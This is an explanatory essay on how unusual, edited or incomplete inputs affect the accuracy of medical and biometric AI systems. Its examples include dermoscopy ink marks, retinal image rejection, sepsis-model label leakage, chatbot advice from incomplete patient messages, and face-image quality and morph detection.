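Hospitals can measure how an unusual input affects accuracy by recording the same patients with and without the change. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) used this method to test whether surgeons' ink markings affected a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device for recognizing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, and the ink shows up in photographs.

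The network had been trained on more than 120,000 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the pictures to remove the marks.

| Picture | Melanomas caught (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the curve |
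|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink marks on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores and more than tripled its false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training pictures of melanomas often included ink, so the network learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer. That would make sense if doctors mostly mark moles they already suspect are cancerous.

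The area under the curve depends only on how the network ranks the moles, and it fell much less than specificity did. The network was therefore still scoring most melanomas above most harmless moles, but a threshold suited to clean pictures was too low for inked ones. A higher threshold for inked pictures would remove many of the false alarms, if the clinic first separated those pictures from the clean ones.

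The network did better on cropped images than on uncropped images of unmarked skin, which suggests that something in the surrounding skin besides ink also caused errors. But 23 melanomas are too few to rule out that cropping occasionally makes the network miss one.

In a later experiment, Winkler, Sies, Fink and colleagues added scale bars, small rulers that show a mole's size. Four of the scale bars cut specificity to between 0%, where every harmless mole produced a false alarm, and 43.9%. The ink experiment dates from 2018, and newer networks may not be affected by ink or rulers.

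A doctor who uses a phone to photograph an X-ray on a screen for a quick opinion adds glare, tilt and the screen's pixel pattern, and loses some of the shades of grey in the original file. Testers could measure the effect on a model's accuracy by running both versions of each X-ray through it. The patients and diagnoses would be identical, so any fall in accuracy would come from the phone photograph.

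### Retinal photographs that the software rejects

The skin network scored the inked pictures without any warning. Systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, often check the quality of the photograph first and reject poor ones. This prevents some wrong results, but patients whose photographs are rejected may leave without a result.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were trying Google's retinal system. Nurses normally emailed photographs to an ophthalmologist and typically waited one to two weeks for results. Google's system could grade a photograph during the visit, but it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it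 to refuse anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients whose photographs failed the check had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses found this especially frustrating when they believed the eye was healthy. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. An edited picture that passes the check may still be too poor to grade reliably. The system also had to upload each picture, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

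*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger Thai study, which screened 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred to specialists, but that figure combines people with signs of disease or poor eyesight with people whose photographs the system could not grade. Retina specialists also checked every image, which would not happen in a clinic that relied on the system alone.

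### From the trial to the clinic

IDx-DR, another retinal system, was the first AI that US regulators allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. In the trial that led to this decision, it returned a result for 96.1% of patients, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). All operators in the trial had completed a standard training course.

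Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, report that the system gave a result for a much lower share, 63.4%, of 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. It rejected the photographs of another 26.1% as too poor to analyse, and staff could not get a full set of pictures from the remaining 10.5%.

Other field results fall between these two or below both. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* reports that a 2024 Chinese screening programme using a system called EVisionAI got usable pictures of 3,392 of 3,694 eyes. MDedge, a medical news outlet, describes a US study in which medical assistants took the photographs in primary care and a trained photographer took them in specialty clinics.

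| Setting | Share that could be graded |
|---|---|
| IDx-DR trial | 96.1% of patients |
| Chinese screening programme | 91.8% of eyes |
| US specialty clinics | 85.5% of photographs |
| Thai clinics | under 80% of photographs |
| German diabetes hospital | 63.4% of patients |
| US primary care | 57.5% of photographs |

Some of these rates look further apart than they are because they use different units. IDx-DR needs four photographs, two of each eye. If 90% of photographs were usable and failures were independent, all four would be usable for 66% of patients.

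The German hospital also used the system under harder conditions than necessary. Staff did not give patients drops to widen their pupils, and they could not retake photographs that the software rejected. IDx-DR normally guides the operator through retakes, as *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes. Hunfeld and colleagues banned retakes to imitate a busy clinic and to compare the staff fairly, but they acknowledge that allowing retakes would have produced more results.

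Practice greatly reduced rejections. On a medical student's first day, the software rejected the pictures of 46.9% of patients. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a 196-day break the rate rose to 18.8%. Cataracts also caused many rejections, and only 32% of people with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres got a result. Patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, and those with rejected pictures were 61.

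Most rejections seem to have been justified. In only 5.1% of all cases did the software reject pictures that ophthalmologists could read. When the software did give a grading, it matched the result of an eye examination through widened pupils for 54.2% of patients, and was too severe for 41.0% and too mild for 4.8%. These figures are not directly comparable with the trial's, because the trial counted mild disease as a negative result and the German study treated it as a separate grade.

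A rejection is not the same as a missed case, because a specialist may still find the disease. Let g be the share of patients the system can grade, s its sensitivity for those patients, and a the share of rejected patients who go on to see a specialist. If rejected patients are as likely as others to have the disease, and specialists always find it, the share of cases found is

g × s + (1 − g) × a.

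If half of the rejected patients saw a specialist, screening with the trial's sensitivity of 87.2% would find 86% of cases at the trial's grading rate and 74% at the German hospital's. If every rejected patient went, the hospital would find 92%, more than the 87.2% the system would find by grading everyone. The benefit of rejecting poor images therefore depends heavily on how easily patients can get to the next appointment. The German figures suggest that access matters even more than the formula implies, because the patients the system could not grade were older and often had other eye problems.

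### When a sepsis score follows the doctor's suspicion

A patient's record can reveal a doctor's suspicion, much as a surgeon's ink mark revealed the surgeon's suspicion in the picture. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (which builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and antibiotics. These orders go into the record, where a prediction model can use them as input. The patient's score then rises and may trigger an alert about suspected sepsis that the doctor is already treating.

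Researchers call this label leakage. A test that counts every score during the hospital stay treats such an alert as a success, even though it comes too late to be an early warning. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, was vulnerable to this problem because its inputs included antibiotics.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and others published an independent test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the area under the curve was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the developer's fact sheet. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An early warning could most help patients whose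 doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but only 7% of the sepsis patients were both in that group and flagged by the model.

Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The researchers considered this too imprecise, and they also disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins.

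Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then measured how much the timing mattered. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, using different parts of each stay. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. The table uses the hospital's threshold of 6, and its last column shows the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

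| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance, flagging roughly a fifth of all patients and catching a fifth of the sepsis cases. The restriction affected most cases, because in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

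Counting only scores from before the first blood culture order lowered the model's area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, while stopping at the first order for intravenous fluids lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the larger drop is consistent with the model's scores reflecting that suspicion. Tjandra said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that including later data "can make the model's performance appear strong".

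But leakage probably explains only part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. Its score fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, presumably because any model has less information early in a stay. The score of Epic's model fell by 0.15, and the extra 0.06 roughly indicates how much that model had relied on the orders.

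### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of the model that uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression formula. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 and let hospitals retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

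It isn't clear whether Epic removed treatments from the new version's inputs. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the original version's weaknesses and write that the new version addressed earlier concerns about method. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists medication administration among the new version's inputs.

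The new version performs much better before treatment begins. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

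The hospitals were already using the new version's alerts, which could have inflated these results. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts them to do both can help make the patient it flagged count as a case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently, without showing clinicians the scores, on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group in 2024. They found an area under the curve of 0.89. Ending the evaluation at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change this figure, but ending it at the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. They nevertheless concluded that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis.

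The lactate result may be less damaging than it looks. Another measure, which tends to be higher when more of the patients have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the comparison was now between sicker patients, who are harder to tell apart. The mix of patients had a similar effect elsewhere in the study. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among those admitted to hospital instead, the area under the curve was also only 0.75.

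A model can also warn of sepsis before its official onset but no earlier than a doctor would have acted. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset at a threshold of 9. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before that onset. Clinicians may act sooner on a written case than on a busy ward, so the lead times that Wong and colleagues measured against real orders are better evidence. Those lead times suggest that the model can warn before the doctor acts, but only in the cases it catches.

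False alarms remain common. At the threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of visits in Massachusetts, and only 11.4% of those involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours after the first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this at another Boston-area hospital group, which had not retrained the model on its own patients. Silencing lowered the area under the curve per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, because an early false alarm could block a correct alert a few hours later, when the patient was about to develop sepsis. A hospital that silences alerts therefore needs to test the model with silencing switched on.

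### Values that nobody measured

A value that nobody observed can also mislead a model. When the record did not say how a patient was getting oxygen, Dutta and colleagues' system assumed that the patient was breathing room air. Most patients are, but a blood oxygen level of 95% is much less reassuring in someone who needs a mask to reach it than in someone breathing room air. If a nurse gives a patient oxygen and records it an hour late, the model may treat the patient as healthier than they are for four scores in a row.

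Staff can cause the same kind of error by entering a convenient value. If a screen requires a breathing rate before a nurse can continue, a nurse who has had no time to count may type 16 or copy the previous entry. Fast breathing can be an early sign of sepsis, so a normal-looking number may keep the score down. The second version of Epic's model can work with a blank field, but it can't distinguish an invented 16 from a measured one. Forcing staff to complete every field could therefore make the prediction less accurate, even though the record looks better.

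A hospital could measure this by asking a second person to count the breathing rate of randomly chosen patients just after a nurse enters it. Running the model on both numbers would show how often using the nurse's entry instead of the counted rate changed whether the patient triggered an alert.

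## Medical questions put to chatbots by patients and clinicians

A hospital record has a field for the breathing rate, so a missing value is easy to see, but a chatbot has no such form, and the user decides which facts to type. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots have scored highly on medical licensing exams, whose questions are mostly vignettes, short written cases that contain every fact needed for the answer. A vignette might describe a 20-year-old man with a sudden, severe headache, a stiff neck and pain in bright light. The man himself might type "my head is killing me, could it be stress?" and leave out the sudden onset, the stiff neck and the pain in bright light.

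A patient's message to a chatbot may leave out the decisive symptoms, use everyday words and suggest a diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such a message and a prepared case the preformulation gap. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which is often most of the work of diagnosis. In a 1975 study it cites, doctors reached the finally accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after only reading the referral letter and taking the history.

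A vignette written in the first person can still be unlike a real patient's question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined 60 first-person vignettes from a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot. The patients in them gave exact symptom durations and counted their inhaler puffs, and half supplied measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results. Who is asking also matters. When the researchers had the cases rewritten as ordinary messages, a doctor rejected one narrated by a relative because the rewriting had changed its urgency or content.

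### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when people have to describe the case themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In late 2024, 1,298 people in the UK played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

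Some participants used one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time.

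The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a chatbot. It named a relevant condition in just under half of cases, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenarios, so users had evidently left out important information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied the rest. One user with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

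In another scenario the patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Two users sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the user who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but the model's mistake was to reassure the other user without asking how the headache had started.

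Users then omitted about half of the models' correct suggestions from their final answers. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

This second loss limits how much a better model could help. If users still adopted only half of the correct suggestions, a model that mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation would raise their success rate to about 50%, barely above the control group's. With the original models, users would have reached about 69% if they had adopted every correct suggestion.

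In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) divide the fall from 95% to 34% a little differently. Replacing the doctors' text with a single message from a user accounted for 12 percentage points, and moving from one message to a conversation accounted for another 19. They attribute the remaining 30 to what users did with the answers. The first two figures are approximate because they depend on the order in which the changes are made.

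The participants were not ill. Real patients might try harder, but they would also have to describe their symptoms without a doctor's written account in front of them, and might be frightened or in pain.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, far better than the real participants. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions had no relationship to that of the human users, so they were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard.

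One reason is that the same model simulated every patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real users varied much more. Some asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions.

The researchers also told GPT-4o to act as if it had no medical knowledge, but an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it was given the scenarios directly. When it played the patient, it could probably still identify which symptoms were worth mentioning and which of the chatbot's suggestions made sense, both of which the human users found difficult.

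### When the model has to take the history

Simulated patients are more useful for testing whether a model asks the right questions. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, a method in which one model plays a patient with a known case and the model under test has to interview it. The simulated patient gave relevant and complete answers 94% of the time and used medical jargon in only 7% of conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis across 2,000 cases.

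| What GPT-4 had to work with | Four possible diagnoses offered | No diagnoses offered |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Patient's first description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Asking questions helped but recovered only part of what the vignette contained. The one-paragraph summary of everything the patient had revealed raised accuracy by only four points with answer choices and one point without them. Most of the loss therefore came from facts that the patient never mentioned or described more vaguely in everyday language. GPT-4's difficulty in combining facts scattered across a conversation accounted for much less of it.

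Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of conversations about skin disease judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete history in 71% of them. It stopped at a point where a single diagnosis was most likely in only 53%. The answer choices also matter, because patients do not arrive with a list of four possible diagnoses that includes the correct one.

Models newer than GPT-4 have shown a similar weakness. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a study, co-authored by a researcher at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, that tested several versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. With the limited information available early in a case, the models tended to jump to conclusions and were wrong 80% of the time, but they did well with more complete information.

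### Typing errors, tone and layout

A chatbot's advice can also change with how a message looks, even when the message contains all the facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' questions in ways that should not affect the answer. They used 61 questions about cancer and 147 from a Reddit medical forum, and tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

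Models often give different answers to the same question, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining effect, in percentage points, on how often the models advised patients to manage the problem at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
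| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy on these questions did not change, which suggests that other answers improved by about as much. Those improvements do not help a patient who needed a doctor but was advised to stay at home. The figures for dramatic and uncertain language are less reliable than the others, because a small Llama model rewrote those messages and may have altered their meaning. The same model classified all the answers.

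Gourabathina and colleagues then applied some of the changes to CRAFT-MD cases, and diagnostic accuracy in conversation fell by 6.5 to 9.1 points. Oddly, typing errors, capital letters and a change of the patient's gender all had nearly the same effect, so something common to all the altered runs may explain part of the fall.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that wording made less difference. The models gave acceptable advice on 81.8% of the original vignettes, which required them to pick one of four levels of urgency. With the same facts in a patient's words, they scored 84.4% when they had to pick a level and 78.7% when they answered freely. These rewrites were cleanly written, so the experiment doesn't show whether typing errors still matter.

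### What the newer tests change

The answer format can matter more than the wording. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it answered in its own words, and in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered answer.

This complicates a widely reported finding from February 2026, by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a newer test of chatbots' advice to patients, also mentions the finding. That percentage comes from four vignettes, each in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the basic version of those four vignettes. The models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original answer format and 50% of the time when they answered freely.

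All the free answers that counted as too low in urgency still told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Of all the free answers, 60% made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. This advice may be sensible, but it works only if the patient makes the check and acts on the result, and a single-message test cannot show whether they would.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a Boston clinic, where 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, although they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot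 took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

None of the 98 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. It does show that a chatbot can collect useful histories from real patients. But each patient was about to see a doctor who had the transcript, so the study did not test what people do when they have to act on a chatbot's answer alone.

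The accuracy figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3 are therefore out of date, and the effect of wording may have shrunk. Newer models still lose accuracy when facts are missing. It is less clear whether people now make better use of correct answers, because the newer tests mostly measure the models' advice and not the users' decisions. Bean and colleagues expected later models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit.

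### Clinicians who paste part of the record

Doctors can also leave out facts, for example by pasting one laboratory result or a screenshot into a chatbot instead of the full record. A high potassium level may suggest kidney disease if the chatbot isn't told that the patient takes a drug that raises potassium. A screenshot can also cut off the date or the units. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often clinicians do this or how much it reduces accuracy.

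Related studies suggest that good exam scores do not guarantee good results in practice. Raman and colleagues describe one in which models that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records. In another, health workers given an LLM's advice reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and they preferred the notes written with its help. But they did not get better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

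To measure how using excerpts of a patient's record affects answers, a hospital could collect questions that clinicians have already asked and run each one again with the full record. Doctors would then judge both answers without knowing which version produced which. The full record might sometimes produce the worse answer, if it buried the important facts among hundreds of irrelevant ones.

### Separate tests for separate failures

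A user may make a wrong decision because they left out a fact, because the model did not ask for it, or because they did not act on a correct answer. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish these causes, and each needs a different test.

To measure how much omissions lower a model's accuracy, testers need messages from real users about cases whose facts are known. They can run the model on each message as written, then again with only the missing facts added, and measure how much accuracy rises.

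Testers can check whether a model asks for the facts it needs by using a patient who knows every fact but reveals each one only when asked, then counting how many important facts the model obtains before it gives advice. Simulated patients suit this test and are fast; Johri and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations in two to three days. Scoring should also credit good questions, as CARE-Bench does when a message contains too little information to choose a level of care.

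Real patients may misunderstand a question that a simulated patient answers perfectly, so promising ways for a chatbot to question patients need to be tested with people. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has a suitable design because its three groups use the same screens in Google's health app and differ only in the instructions given to the model.

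Testing whether people act on correct advice requires human participants. Researchers could give everyone the same correct advice, vary how many other possibilities appear beside it, and record what each person decides. A control group without the advice would show whether it helped.

The accuracy lost when users omit a fact overlaps with the accuracy lost when the model doesn't ask for it, so testers should not add the two together. In the nine Oxford conversations where the user never supplied the missing information, either a fuller first message or a good question from the model might have prevented the problem. Developers have much more control over the model's questions than over what a worried person thinks to mention.

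## Checking an input before the model runs

Face search and risk score software usually can't ask for a missing fact as a chatbot can, but other software could inspect the input first and block it or warn the operator. The simplest checks look at a single value or file, and later ones try to determine how someone made a picture.

### Format and range checks

A format check confirms that a value has the expected type and units, and a range check confirms that the value is possible. Each check either passes the value or returns an error message. If a nurse types 98.6 into a temperature field that expects degrees Celsius, an upper limit of 45 will catch the mistake. If someone enters a weight in pounds, such as 154, into a field for kilograms, the number passes because some patients do weigh 154 kilograms. Comparing the new entry with last week's weight of 70 kilograms would catch the error.

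These checks can also keep a model within the conditions under which it was validated. For example, a hospital's software could withhold the Epic Sepsis Model's first-hour scores, which researchers left out of their test of the model, and tell staff that the patient's blood count is missing.

If a hospital sets narrow limits on the values a range check accepts, the check catches more typing mistakes but also rejects true readings from the sickest patients, whose values are often extreme. No range check will catch a normal breathing rate that a nurse made up.

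For photographs, the equivalent check is a minimum size in pixels. An operator can defeat it by enlarging a small picture, which adds pixels but no detail.

### What face-quality software measures

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025) sets out how software should score a face photograph. The German Federal Office for Information Security leads the development of OFIQ, a free program that implements the standard. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's border databases, describes the project's history in *OFIQ*.

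The program takes one picture, finds the largest face in it and locates 98 points on that face. It then returns an overall score from 0 to 100, along with separate scores for individual properties, including these:

- Sharpness. A classifier combines the results of three kinds of filter that respond to abrupt changes in brightness.
- Pose. A neural network estimates how far the head is turned, tilted and raised or lowered.
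- Distance between the eyes. This is a count of pixels, which limits how much detail the face can contain.
- Occlusion. The program looks for anything opaque in front of the face. Spectacle frames, dark lenses and bright reflections count, but beards don't.

The overall score comes from MagFace, a face recognition model whose embeddings have a larger magnitude when a face is easier to recognize.

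The standard covers photographs for identity documents, photographs for enrolling people in a database, and probe images that need an immediate answer, such as those from a border gate. For such probes, only the overall score and measures of the face's size and position are mandatory. Measures of sharpness, pose and occlusion are optional, so a product can meet the standard without them. The check that only one face is present is also optional. Without it, the software might score the face of a bystander who stood closer to the camera than the suspect.

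The standard sets no minimum scores. eu-LISA says the right minimum depends on the system and its use, and that a separate technical report will recommend values. It also acknowledges that skin colour affects OFIQ's exposure scores, so a fixed minimum for exposure could reject more photographs of some groups than others.

### Choosing a minimum score

A quality check can reject a usable picture, which wastes time, or accept an unusable one, which leads to a recognition error later. To compare these two errors, testers sort pictures by quality score, discard the worst step by step, and plot how often the rest fail to match another photograph of the same person.

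Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, illustrates this with eight pictures, three of which fail to match:

| Pictures discarded | Failures among the rest | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Worst one | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Worst two | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| Worst three | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |

A perfect quality tool would have given the three failures the lowest scores, so discarding the three lowest-scoring pictures would have left no failures. This tool gave the second-lowest score to a picture that would have matched, so discarding it raised the failure rate. The remaining failure had the third-highest score.

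NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* applies the method to webcam photographs of arriving travellers. NIST set the match threshold so that 15 accurate face recognition algorithms missed 1% of true matches when comparing these photographs with good visa-style portraits. Discarding the worst 1% of the photographs should have removed every miss, but the quality tools did not always give low scores to the pictures that failed. They were better at finding barely recognizable faces than at finding the worst 5% of pictures. Yang reports that they did worse on pictures from kiosks, which varied more in pose, lighting and background. Progress has been slow, and Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports that in September 2025 some tools from 2022 and 2023 still ranked in the top five in several categories.

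The best minimum also depends on whether someone can take another picture. Let r be the share of pictures rejected and e the share of the rest that fail to match. If nobody can replace the rejected pictures, the share of people the system misses is

r + (1 − r) × e.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face recognition system misses the right person in 5% of images without a quality check, and that rejecting the worst 5% of images lowers the miss rate among the rest to 3%. If rejected images count as misses, the total rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.9%. This hardly matters at a border gate, because the traveller can look at the camera again. A detective with a single CCTV still cannot retake it, so rejecting it makes sense only if that prevents enough false leads.

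NIST's curves don't measure false leads. To choose a minimum image quality, a police force would need its own curve showing how often the wrong person tops the candidate list as the force rejects more pictures from its usual cameras. Even a strict minimum wouldn't prevent false matches from clear pictures of people who aren't in the gallery.

### When editing raises the quality score

A high quality score doesn't mean a picture is genuine. In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) merged photographs of two people into one realistic face and scored the quality of the results with OFIQ. The merged faces averaged about 85 in both photograph collections, while the genuine photographs averaged 57 in the first and 62 in the second. If the scores in the first collection follow a bell curve, a minimum score of 70 would reject about three quarters of the genuine photographs but only 3%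 of the merged ones.

Kabbani and colleagues studied passport fraud, but New York detectives once merged faces too, and other police edits could have a similar effect. The standard treats a sharp, front-facing portrait with open eyes and a closed mouth as ideal. A detective who pastes in open eyes and turns the face toward the camera brings the picture closer to that ideal, so its score may rise even if the new features are wrong. A rejection could also encourage such edits, as it did in the Thai eye clinics, where nurses sometimes edited pictures that the software had rejected. The quality check should therefore run on the original file.

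Some software checks photographs for merged faces. NIST's *FATE MORPH* ranks these detectors by how many merged faces they miss when tuned to wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs. At that rate, a system handling 25,000 genuine photographs a month, roughly the number of monthly searches on Britain's Police National Database, would wrongly flag 75 of them.

### Drawings and generated faces

A composite can pass a quality check, so the next step is a classifier that labels the picture as a photograph, a drawing or a computer-generated image. Pencil sketches should be easy to recognize because they lack colour and skin texture. Composites built from pieces of photographs are probably harder, and a police force would have to test the classifier on composites from its own files.

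Researchers have done much more work on detecting AI-generated images. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) found that a simple method works well. A general-purpose image model turns the picture into a list of numbers, much as Norman and Farid's classifier does to predict failed searches, and one added layer turns those numbers into a score for how likely the picture is to be generated. The table shows the share of generated images caught by this method, using a model called DINOv3, and by three specialized detectors.

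| Detector | Original file | After recapture from a screen or print | After sending through a social app |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with one added layer | 93.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| DDA | 89.5% | 29.8% | 53.2% |
| SAFE | 79.2% | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| NPR | 74.9% | 8.3% | 0.2% |

The test pictures came from a collection that *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced to imitate what happens to images in use. As the pictures got worse, the share of real ones that the DINOv3 detector wrongly flagged also fell, from 4.9% to 3.6% after recapture and 2.0% after sending. The detector had become more likely to label any picture real, so a "real" result for a recaptured or forwarded picture is weak evidence that it is authentic.

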